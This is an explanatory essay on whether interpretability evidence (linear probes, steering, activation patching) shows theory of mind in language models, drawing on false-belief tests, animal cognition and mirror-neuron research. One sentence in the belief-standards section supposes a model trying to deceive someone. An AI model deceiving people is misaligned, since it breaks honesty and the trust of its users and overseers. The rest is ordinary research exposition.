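# Whether interpretability evidence shows theory of mind in language models

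## False-belief stories and how researchers look inside a language model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wants and feelings, to oneself and others and use them to predict and explain behaviour. People rely on it when they guess where a colleague will look for a missing key. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. More recently, researchers have asked whether it also exists in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict the next word from enormous quantities of text. Some researchers give a model stories and mark its answers to questions about them. Interpretability researchers also examine the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, looking for anything that corresponds to a character's belief or feeling. How strongly such a finding supports claims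 about social understanding depends on what the stories test and what the researchers' tools can detect.

### Why the test needs a false belief

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them helps predict behaviour. They showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah four short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. After each tape, she chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to take cement blocks off a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff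 proposed that Sarah took the actor to want the bananas and to know how to reach them.

Other explanations fit the same result. Premack and Woodruff discussed whether Sarah might have completed a familiar sequence of events or picked what she would have done in the actor's place. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, asked why she could not have predicted the actor's next move from his behaviour without considering his mind. This is usually called behaviour-reading.

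Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, describe a case in which A knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees B searching for food. A may expect B to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there. When B's belief is true, the belief and the facts lead to the same prediction, so a correct prediction doesn't show which of them A used. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper therefore asked for a test in which the belief is false. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016), in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations*, recount Dennett's example of a puppet show. Children squeal with delight when Punch throws around a box that he thinks contains Judy, because they saw her slip out of it. Bennett suggested letting the chimpanzee see someone turn a key while the actor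 is not looking.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the false-belief story into a test for children in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into what is now the standard form. Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The correct answer is "basket", because Sally still believes the chocolate is there, even though it is now in the box. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly, and younger children tend to get it wrong.

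A second version of the story, in which Sally stays and watches, serves as the control:

| | Sally is out when Anne moves the chocolate | Sally watches Anne move it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chocolate is | box | box |
| Where Sally believes it is | basket | box |
| Where Sally will look | basket | box |

A study by Moll and her colleagues shows why false-belief tests need a control. They looked for signs of tension, such as lip-biting, in 2.5-year-olds as a puppet went back to a container whose contents another puppet had spoiled. In the first experiment, the second puppet spoiled the contents out of malice. The children showed tension in 31% of trials in which the first puppet had a false belief and 28% of trials in which it had watched the damage happen, so the 31% alone is not good evidence that they understood false belief. Moll and her colleagues suspected that the children felt sorry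 for the victim. When the damage was accidental, the children showed tension in 44% of the false-belief trials and 6% of the trials in which the puppet had seen it happen.

Even with a control, a child can pass the task without any idea of belief. A child who has learned that people look for things where they last put them will say "basket". Bennett's answer was to vary what the other party can and cannot see until the behavioural rules needed to cover every case become far more complicated than the assumption that beliefs guide action. This argument rests on relative simplicity, so a single story gives it little support.

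Failing a false-belief test is also hard to interpret. Bloom and German point out that a child has to follow two characters, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a similar task about an outdated photograph that involves no false beliefs. And a child can reason about minds without passing the test. Two-year-olds name a toy and gesture to its location more often when their parent did not see where it went.

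Language models pose a further problem because the Sally-Anne story and its answer appear widely in their training text. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a person and a model could earn the same score by quite different means, since a match in inputs and outputs provides little evidence about the mechanism between them. They conclude that researchers have to study the mechanism.

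### From a story to a next-word score

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, using values it learned in training. Suppose the text is the Sally-Anne story followed by the unfinished sentence "Sally will look for the chocolate in the". The model scores every token in its vocabulary as a continuation, and the two scores of interest are those for "basket" and "box".

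Between the first vectors and the scores lies a stack of layers. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 of them and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write this as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

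where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is that layer's computation. The vector at each token is thus a running total of the starting values and every layer's contribution so far. Researchers call this total the residual stream. The numbers that a network computes internally while it processes a given text, including those in the residual stream, are its activations.

A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately, while the attention part moves information between tokens through several attention heads that work in parallel. A head working at the word "look" assigns weights to that word and the ones before it, mixes information from their vectors according to those weights, and adds the result to the vector at "look". Heads cannot use later tokens, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. The combined output of the heads in a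 layer is the sum of their outputs, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) sets out, so an experimenter can alter one head without changing the others in that layer.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last token by a large table of weights to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "basket" has a logit of 5 and "box" a logit of 3, then "basket" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The logit of the belief answer minus the logit of the fact answer is therefore a convenient measure of which answer the model favors, and it shows small shifts even when the top answer stays the same.

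### Linear probes

This running total may contain something that corresponds to "Sally believes the chocolate is in the basket". A common hypothesis is that models store concepts as features, which are directions in the space of activations, each a particular mix of many numbers. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that this lets a model hold more features than it has numbers per token, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

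A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. They run the model on many stories, record the activation x at a chosen token and layer, and label each story y = 1 if Sally believes the chocolate is in the basket and y = 0 if she does not. Then they fit a logistic regression. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) gives it in this form, with the weights written here as w:

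P(y = 1 | x) = σ(x·w), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x·w is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ converts this sum to a value between 0 and 1.

If the vector had only two numbers, the fitted weights might be w = (2, −1). In the story where Sally is out of the room, the activation at the last token is (1.5, 0.5), so the weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the probe gives a probability of 0.92. In the story where she watches, the activation is (0.2, 1.4), so the sum is −1 and the probability is 0.27. The probe has classified both stories correctly. If it does as well on stories that weren't used to fit it, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two situations.

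A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner compare a probe to someone who works out a word from the ripples made by block letters falling into a pond. The ripples carry information about the word, but the pond does not represent it in any interesting sense. Probes can also pick up the wrong property. In the two stories above, Sally has a false belief exactly when she is out of the room, so the direction (2, −1) might track her absence rather than her belief. To separate the two, a researcher would add stories in which Sally goes out but watches through the window, or leaves only after Anne has moved the chocolate.

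### Steering

To find out whether a direction affects the answer, researchers have to intervene on it. This follows the account of causation that Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher James Woodward, in which X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

Steering is the simplest intervention. The experimenter adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model is running, and the later layers compute from the changed activations. In the small example, the story in which Sally watches has activation (0.2, 1.4), and adding the direction w = (2, −1) once gives (2.2, 0.4). The probe's probability rises from 0.27 to 0.98, but adding w always raises x·w, so this rise is not evidence about the model's behaviour. A shift in the model's answer from "box" towards "basket" would show that the direction affects what the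 model writes. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, cites two studies in which steering along probe directions significantly changed how models did on questions about beliefs.

Adding a direction can change the model's answer for different reasons. It might alter whatever represents Sally's belief, or it might just make the word "basket" more likely in any sentence. Researchers can help distinguish these by asking the steered model where the chocolate really is, since the answer should still be "box" if only the belief changed. A large enough change will also push the activations outside the range that real text produces, and the model might then do almost anything. Researchers can check for this by adding a random direction of the same length, which should have much less effect.

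### Activation patching

Activation patching uses activations from real runs of the model instead of invented ones. The experimenter runs the model on two texts that differ as little as possible, then runs it on the second text again while replacing one chosen activation with its value from the first run. Van Duijn and colleagues call these three runs, in order, the clean run, the corrupted run and the patched run.

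 The size of the effect is the share of the gap between the two runs that the copied activation closes:

effect = (P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

For example, a model might give "basket" a probability of 0.80 after the clean text, in which Sally is out, and 0.10 after the corrupted text, in which she watches. The experimenter copies the output of one attention head from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the probability rises to 0.66. The effect is this rise divided by the gap between the two original runs, or 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8. That head's output accounts for most of the difference between the model's answers to the two stories, and later layers use it.

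Some positive results are trivial. Copying the whole vector at the last token after the final layer always gives an effect of 1, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. Copying the starting vectors of all the words that differ between the texts also gives 1, because it swaps the stories. Patches between these two extremes are more informative, because they show at which layer, and through which heads, the difference moves from the words about Sally to the end of the sentence. A full search, which patches each token at each layer, takes 1,920 separate runs for a 60-token story and a 32-layer model.

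The meaning of the copied activation depends on the pair of texts. These two stories differ both in whether Sally is in the room and in what she believes, so a head with an effect of 0.8 could be passing on either fact. A second pair, in which Sally is out of the room both times but the chocolate starts in a different container, would hold her absence constant and vary her belief. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because models often carry the same information along several routes, and the others may make up for the one the experimenter changed.

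### Comparing two directions

Researchers often want to know whether a model uses the same direction for two things, such as one character's belief and another's. The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Take the probe direction for Sally's belief, (2, −1), and suppose that a probe trained on stories about a boy named Max has the direction (3, −1). The products add up to 6 + 1 = 7, the lengths are √5 and √10, and the cosine is 7 / 7.07, or 0.99. A third probe, for where the chocolate really is, has the direction (1, 2). Its cosine with Sally's is (2 − 2) / 5 = 0.

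A cosine of 0.99 means that the two probes read nearly the same mix of activations. It does not show what that mix tracks, since the directions would match just as well if both probes had picked up on a character leaving the room. Intermediate values need a baseline. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so 0.3 is far more than chance, although the angle is still about 73 degrees. Activations in real models tend to cluster in part of the space, which raises the cosine between unrelated features, so a fairer baseline is the cosine between pairs of unrelated features from the same model.

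## What would count as theory of mind in a model

Suppose that researchers find a direction in a model's activations that tracks Sally's belief, and that adding it changes the model's answer from "box" to "basket". People could accept both results and still disagree about whether the model has a theory of mind, because the phrase can express at least four claims:

- Performance: the model answers as someone who understood other minds would.
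- Representation: something inside the model stands for what others believe, want or feel.
- Use: the model produces its answers from those representations.
- Specificity: the mechanism that does this deals only with minds.

### How the four claims come apart

A program could store ten thousand false-belief stories with their correct answers and look up the answer whenever it was given one of them. It would get every one of those stories right without representing the characters' minds.

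A program that looks up its answers could also have a routine that works out where each character believes each object to be and writes the results to a file. If the program never opens the file, it represents beliefs without using them, even though a researcher could always read Sally's belief from the file. Some philosophers would not call an unread record a representation. Distinguishing between representing beliefs and using them is still helpful, because probes test for representation while steering and patching test for use.

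Once the program answers from the file, it can handle new stories, and changing Sally's entry from "basket" to "box" changes its answer. But the routine that fills the file might be domain-general, handling outdated information the same way whether or not a mind holds it. It might treat Sally, an old photograph of the room and last year's train timetable all as sources that missed an update. The program would satisfy specificity only if it had a separate routine for minds.

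The ordinary concept of theory of mind requires both representation and use, because it involves attributing mental states and predicting from them. Performance is evidence of that ability, but the lookup program performs well without it, and a three-year-old who has it may perform badly because the question is confusing. The concept doesn't require specificity, since someone who worked out Sally's belief and the content of an old photograph by the same reasoning would still know what Sally thinks. Whether the brain has regions specialised for thinking about minds is a question about how people attribute mental states.

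To count as theory of mind, a general mechanism must be able to use Sally's entry, together with what she wants, to predict what she will do. Otherwise there would be little reason to call the entry a belief, since the program could keep the same kind of entry for a photograph, which doesn't act.

### Matching people's answers or their computation

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about language models to a similar ambiguity. They describe mind-reading as a mapping from an agent's actions to the mental states behind them. People carry out this mapping by some computation f, and a model by some computation f′. A researcher can ask whether f and f′ give the same output or whether they are the same computation. Hu and colleagues also distinguish a stronger claim, that the shared computation is theory-like,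 meaning that it contains a model of how mental states cause actions and runs it backwards from the actions to their likely causes.

The same output can come from different computations. In the mirror test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching the forehead counts as evidence of self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself, nor would it show that the test is worthless for children.

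Hu and colleagues think this explains why published findings conflict. Both sides can be right, because most studies that find theory of mind in language models show that the models match people's answers, while most that find none alter the stories to show that the models reach their answers differently from people.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to study the computation, partly because nobody could test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They also worry that scores can improve for the wrong reason. A multiplication program that adds every problem it gets wrong to a lookup table will score higher without changing its method. A company that keeps updating a model on the test questions it failed could raise the model's score in the same way, so they recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed. A model may also answer correctly by relying on what is usually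 true. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model that ignores Anne entirely could still guess that she will look in the kitchen, because forks are usually kept there.

A different risk with harder stories is that a model may fail them partly because of poor physical reasoning. In one story, a transparent plastic bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A model that says the character expects chocolate may have failed to connect transparency with being able to see inside. People also do worse on such variations, though language models do even worse.

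The ordinary concept of theory of mind does not require a model to match the human computation. A pocket calculator multiplies even though it works in binary and most people do not. The lookup table falls short because it covers only the problems stored in it, and making it more human-like would not fix that. Psychologists also disagree about what the human computation is. Besides an inverted theory, Hu and colleagues mention simulation through one's own decision-making and a direct mapping from visible features to mental attributes. A model could therefore compute differently from people and still represent and use beliefs.

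### The behaviour-reading problem

Even a detailed account of a computation may leave it unclear whether the computation is about minds. Animal researchers have argued over this for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes a 2000 experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues in which a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across an enclosure. Some food lay in the open, and some behind a barrier that blocked the dominant animal's view. Subordinates reliably preferred the food the dominant animal could not see. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what others see.

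Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli replied in 2007 that this was behaviour-reading. A subordinate has no access to the dominant animal's visual experience, so it must rely on things it can observe, such as the direction of the dominant's head and the position of the barrier. It could connect these directly to behaviour with a rule such as "keep away from food when a dominant animal has a clear line to it". Penn and Povinelli accepted that tracking lines of gaze is sophisticated, but held that it involves only "behavioral, rather than mental, intervening variables".

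The argument applies to any cue. Suppose an observer infers from cue C that Sally believes X, and from this belief that she will do B. Someone who has merely learned that C leads to B will make the same prediction. One such rule is that people look for things where they last put them. If a researcher adds a story with a new cue, the sceptic can add a rule to cover it.

Bennett's reply is that the argument needs more and more rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers pointed out in 2013 that Penn and Povinelli already needed at least nine to cover the chimpanzee experiments of the time. The philosopher Cameron Buckner objects that some versions of the argument demand mind-reading that doesn't depend on observable cues. People would fail that test too, since they have to infer what others think from what others say and do.

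In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) write that the psychologist Andrew Whiten's proposal has the best chance of satisfying both sides. He suggested looking for an intervening variable, a single internal state that many cues can produce and that many behaviours depend on. An animal that connects five cues with four behaviours needs 5 × 4 = 20 links if each pair has its own rule, but only 5 + 4 = 9 if every cue acts through one state. Adding a cue then takes one new link instead of four.

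Animal researchers have to infer such a state from behaviour. In a language model, researchers can look for it in the activations and change it. If they found one state that responded to many kinds of evidence about Sally and affected many answers about her, a collection of separate rules would be a poor explanation of those answers. But Penn and Povinelli also allow for intervening variables, as long as they are behavioural. The state might represent the last place where Sally had a clear view of the chocolate rather than where she believes it is, and researchers would need further tests to tell which.

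### Tests that draw on the subject's own experience

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to get around the problem. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look alike except for their colour. It can see through one pair but not the other. Then it watches someone else put on one of the pairs. The animal has never seen others wear these goggles before, so it can't have learned a rule linking the colour to their behaviour. It has to use its own experience of wearing them to predict what the other wearer will do.

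Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks (2008) tried this with 18-month-old infants, using blindfolds. As Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, some infants wore an ordinary blindfold and others wore a trick one that looked opaque but was see-through up close. All then watched a blindfolded adult turn towards a toy. Infants who had worn the trick blindfold followed the adult's gaze more often. Atsushi Senju and colleagues later combined the blindfolds with a false-belief test. An adult watched a toy go into one of two boxes, then put on a blindfold, after which the toy disappeared. Only infants who had experienced the blindfold as opaque looked towards the box where the adult would wrongly expect the toy.

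In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) adapted the test for 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. An experimenter showed each ape objects beside a cloth barrier and then behind it. The cloth was see-through at close range for 24 apes and opaque for 23, but the two barriers looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a character in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. While the man was behind the barrier, the character moved the object to the other box, then left with it. When the man came back, he reached towards the space between the boxes for six seconds while an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked.

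Kano and colleagues scored each ape by

(T − D) / (T + D)

where T is the time spent looking at the box where the man last saw the object and D is the time spent looking at the other box. An ape that looked at them for two seconds and one second would score 0.33. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque scored higher than the others (p = 0.033, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if the barrier had no effect). Their scores were also above zero (p = 0.019), while those of the see-through group were not reliably different from zero.

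This is modest evidence. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box during the reach and contributed no score, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). Other researchers have had trouble replicating this version of the looking test with human infants and adults, although Kano and colleagues reproduced their own earlier result with apes.

A subject can learn what a barrier does and still fail such tests. Lonardo and colleagues gave pet dogs experience with two tunnels of different colours, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. When an experimenter then sat out of sight and made chopping noises, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see her through, so they had learned which screen was which. Yet they followed her gaze no more readily when she looked through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. In a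 second experiment, dogs did not prefer to steal the treat that the opaque screen hid from her.

Sceptics have offered other explanations for the positive results. Heyes suggested that infants who had worn the trick blindfold might have found it less distracting and so watched the toy's removal more closely. Kano and colleagues checked for this in apes and found no difference between the groups in attention to the barrier or the moving object. A harder objection is that an ape may learn only that a barrier blocks lines of sight, then apply a rule it already has about how others behave when something is in the way. Meltzoff and Brooks reply that even this involves learning how the barrier affects oneself and applying it to someone else. Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment does not exclude the line-of-sight account, but it does count against the simple rule that agents search where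 they last saw a thing, because both groups of apes watched identical actions and expected different things.

Another question is how closely the represented state must resemble a belief. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggest that apes and infants may have a minimal theory of mind, which records where an agent last encountered an object. That record is enough to predict where Sally will look in the Sally-Anne story. But suppose Sally puts a wrapped parcel in the basket without knowing that it contains the chocolate. Someone relying on the same kind of record would predict that she'll look there for chocolate, though she has no reason to. Asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, quoted in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, answered "a definite yes" if the term is understood broadly, and perhaps no if it means understanding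 false beliefs.

Researchers have also tried the blindfold test on machines. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2015) used 60 simulated agents, a third of which learned the effects of wearing an opaque blindfold before they watched a blindfolded mentor turn its head. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* (2020) adapted Senju's version for humanoid robots. In both projects, the designers gave the system a component for learning from its own blindfold experience. A pass is therefore evidence that the design works, but little evidence of what a general-purpose learner would learn on its own.

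A test for a language model would need a barrier other than a blindfold, because the model's training text already describes blindfolds. A researcher could invent a formatting tag and train two copies of a model, one that can read text inside the tag and one for which that text is masked out. The researcher would then ask both copies whether another model, given the same document, knows what the tagged passage contains. Any difference in their answers would have to come from their own experience with the tag. The line-of-sight objection would still apply, since a copy might have learned only that tagged text is unavailable.

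### Standards for calling an internal state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a state inside a model counts as one of the model's own beliefs, such as a belief that Paris is in France. Economists can measure people's beliefs by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive money and may not be motivated by it. Researchers can, however, read and edit all of a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there for an internal representation of truth. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

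Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones very well, but their test set had sentences such as "Penguins can fly" and no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

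Coherence means that a probe's readings fit together, so a sentence and its negation should get opposite readings, and a paraphrase should get the same reading as the original. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd and the claim that it is even should get opposite readings, even though nobody knows which is true. But a probe that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement could also be coherent, so coherence alone doesn't show what a probe tracks.

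Uniformity means that one way of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to the sizes of numbers. The evidence for it is mixed at best. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity mainly for practical reasons, since it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer.

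Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its text, as it would rely on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, the state was probably functioning as a belief. Such tests are harder to design than tests of grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing. For example, a model trying to deceive someone also benefits from true beliefs.

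A representation of Sally's belief needs somewhat different tests from a belief of the model's own:

| Standard | The model's belief that the chocolate is in the box | The model's representation of Sally's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | readings match the facts | readings match what Sally believes, true or false |
| Coherence | "in the box" and "not in the box" get opposite readings | the same holds within Sally's beliefs, which may contradict the facts and Anne's beliefs |
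| Uniformity | one method works for chocolate, cities and numbers | one method works whether Sally saw, heard or guessed where the chocolate is |
| Use | changing the state changes where the model says the chocolate is | changing the state changes where Sally will look, but not where the chocolate is |

Uniformity is especially helpful against the behaviour-reading objection. A state that tracks the last place where Sally saw the chocolate will pass every test in which she learns things by seeing them. It will fail if Anne phones to say that she has moved the chocolate, or if Sally finds a torn wrapper and wrongly concludes that someone has eaten it. Such cases are easy to put into a story, though very hard to stage for an ape. A sceptic could propose separate rules for phone calls and wrappers, but researchers can check whether the model has separate mechanisms for these cases or one state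 that they all feed into. None of the four standards requires specificity, so a general routine for outdated information could meet them all.

### A formal definition from 2026

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, defines the problem by what a machine has to learn. It observes an agent a in an environment e and learns a mapping f that assigns them a model m:

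f(a, e) = m

The model m then takes an environment and returns a set of "insights" about the agent, which may include its intention, next decision or emotional state. For Sally, f would produce a model of Sally. Given the room, this model would return her belief that the chocolate is in the basket, the prediction that she will look there, or both.

On its own, this definition is weaker than the ordinary concept. A lookup table is a mapping, and Cuzzolin doesn't specify what the insights are, so a system that returned only Sally's future movements would satisfy the equations without representing her beliefs. The eight principles that accompany the definition add requirements for several kinds of insight, estimates of uncertainty and the ability to handle beliefs about beliefs. They also require the machine to keep updating its models of others by watching and interacting, and to look for new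 evidence when a case is ambiguous.

Some of these requirements are stricter than the ordinary concept of theory of mind. A person who could no longer form lasting memories might still follow Sally's story and understand what she believes. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training is in a similar position, because it can revise its representation of Sally only within a single text.

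Another of Cuzzolin's principles is that a machine with no evidence about an agent should start by simulating that agent with its own thinking process. The definition does not require this, and a system could represent Sally's belief without modelling itself. Cuzzolin suggests that language models' ability to analyse their own reasoning could be a starting point for such simulation, but leaves this to future work.

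## Mirror neurons and the argument that matching activity is understanding

Cuzzolin's idea that a machine could start by simulating other agents resembles simulation theory, a long-standing view that people understand others by running their own mental processes as if they were in the other person's situation. Someone who wonders where a friend will look for a lost key can imagine having lost it and see which place comes to mind. According to the main rival, theory theory, people infer mental states from what they know about how minds work, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever.

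In the 1990s, neuroscientists discovered mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. These cells seemed to provide a mechanism for simulation theory, and many researchers concluded that they let the observer understand the action. One might draw a similar conclusion when a language model uses the same feature for a speaker's own state and for someone else's. Neuroscientists have spent thirty years testing how well this inference from matching activity to understanding holds for brains.

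### What makes the cells fire

Researchers in Parma reported the first mirror neurons in 1992, after recording from single cells in macaque monkeys. The cells were in area F5, a part of the premotor cortex that helps plan hand and mouth movements. Hickok (2009), in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, reviews the most detailed early study, in which 17% of the sampled F5 cells were mirror neurons. A typical one fired when the monkey grasped a piece of food and again when it watched an experimenter do so. The monkey did not seem to be preparing a movement of its own while it watched. The cell stopped firing when the experimenter's grasp ended and stayed quiet while the food came closer, until the monkey reached for it. The monkey's hand and mouth muscles also showed no activity while it watched.

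The cells differ in how exactly the two actions have to match. Cook, Bird and colleagues (2014), in *Mirror Neurons*, describe three types:

- Strictly congruent cells fire for the same action done and seen, such as picking something up between finger and thumb.
- Broadly congruent cells fire for one action done and for one or more similar actions seen, such as grasps with the hand or the mouth.
- Logically related cells fire for different actions, such as seeing someone put food down and picking it up oneself.

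About 30% of mirror neurons are strictly congruent by the estimate of Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues (2022), in *Mirror neurons 30 years later*.

Some mirror neurons respond even when the monkey can't see the end of the action. In 2001, Umiltà and colleagues showed monkeys an object, hid it behind a screen, and had an experimenter reach behind the screen. More than half of the mirror neurons they tested still fired. Early studies had found that the cells did not respond to a mimed grasp with no object present, so supporters of the theory took the firing to reflect the action's meaning rather than its appearance. Hickok's simpler explanation is that the monkey remembers the object, and the memory has the same effect on the cells as seeing it. He also points out that nobody measured what the monkeys understood.

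Evidence from humans is mostly indirect because researchers can rarely record from single neurons in living people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, shows that parts of the premotor and parietal cortex are active both when people act and when they watch others act. Bonini and colleagues count only one study that recorded single human neurons in both situations.

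### The argument from matching

In 2001, Giacomo Rizzolatti, Leonardo Fogassi and Vittorio Gallese proposed that monkeys and people understand an action by directly matching it to their own motor representation of that action. On their account, an observer who sees a grasp understands it because seeing it activates the observer's own motor representation of grasping. The three researchers define understanding modestly, as having an internal description of the action and using it to organise later behaviour. An observer who recognises a grasp and acts accordingly understands it in this sense.

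Gallese and Goldman (1998), in *Mirror neurons and the simulation theory of mind-reading*, had already linked the cells to mental states. When a monkey is about to grasp a nut, they proposed, activity in its mirror neurons constitutes a plan to grasp. When it watches someone else grasp a nut, the activity constitutes the same plan, but the monkey can see who is acting and tags the plan as the other's. On this account, the monkey identifies the goal behind the movement by having the same plan itself. Gallese and Goldman presented this as a possible part of mind-reading, or a forerunner of it.

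Both theories depend on an argument of this form:

1. The same cells fire when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it.
2. Seeing the action therefore puts the observer in the state that the actor is in.
3. Being in that state is, or produces, an understanding of what the actor is doing.

On the direct-matching account, being in the same state as the actor is enough for understanding. Gallese and Goldman also require the observer to attribute that state to the actor, which a match alone doesn't show.

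### How close the match is

Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees one, but the two actions match less closely than the word "mirror" suggests. "Logically related" mirror neurons fire for performed and observed actions with different goals. Many others are sensitive to details unrelated to the actor's goal. In the studies that Cook and colleagues review, 64% of mirror neurons responded more strongly to a grasp that moved in one direction, 53% were sensitive to whether the action was within the watching monkey's reach, and 74% were sensitive to the angle of view.

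Other cells seem to generalise across movements. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* (Steinhorst and Funke, 2014) describes an experiment in which two monkeys picked things up with ordinary pliers and with reversed pliers, which close when the hand opens. Activity in F5 was the same with both, although the hand made opposite movements. These cells come closer to coding a goal, at least in the sense of taking hold of an object.

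Bonini and colleagues argue that mirror neurons are important, but accept that the mechanism is not the one-to-one matching that researchers first described. Recent recordings suggest that the match between an action done and an action seen appears mostly across populations of cells and less often in individual ones. Bonini and colleagues defend the broader claim that brain areas mainly concerned with an animal's own actions also carry information about the actions of others. This claim is well supported, but it is a weaker starting point for the argument that matching activity is understanding. An area could carry both kinds of information in quite different patterns of activity, and then the observer would not be in the actor's state in any obvious sense.

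The same problem affects brain scans. The smallest region that an fMRI scan can distinguish contains many neurons, so one group of cells could respond to performing an action and a neighbouring group to seeing it. Researchers have tried to get around this by using the fact that neurons respond less to something repeated. If performing an action reduces the response to seeing the same action straight afterwards, the two probably involve the same cells. Cook and colleagues cite several studies that found this effect in premotor and parietal cortex.

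### Whether watching puts the observer in the actor's state

A monkey that watches a grasp usually sits still, so its brain can't be in quite the same state as that of the one grasping. Bonini and colleagues report that premotor cells that send commands to the spinal cord often fire less during observation. Observation activity in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly, looks more like activity when the monkey has to hold back a movement than when it makes one.

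Simulation theorists can accept this, because simulating an action means planning it without moving, as people do when they imagine kicking a ball. Their theory requires only that the plan be the same in observation as in action. But whether some activity counts as a plan depends partly on what the rest of the brain does with it, and that differs during observation.

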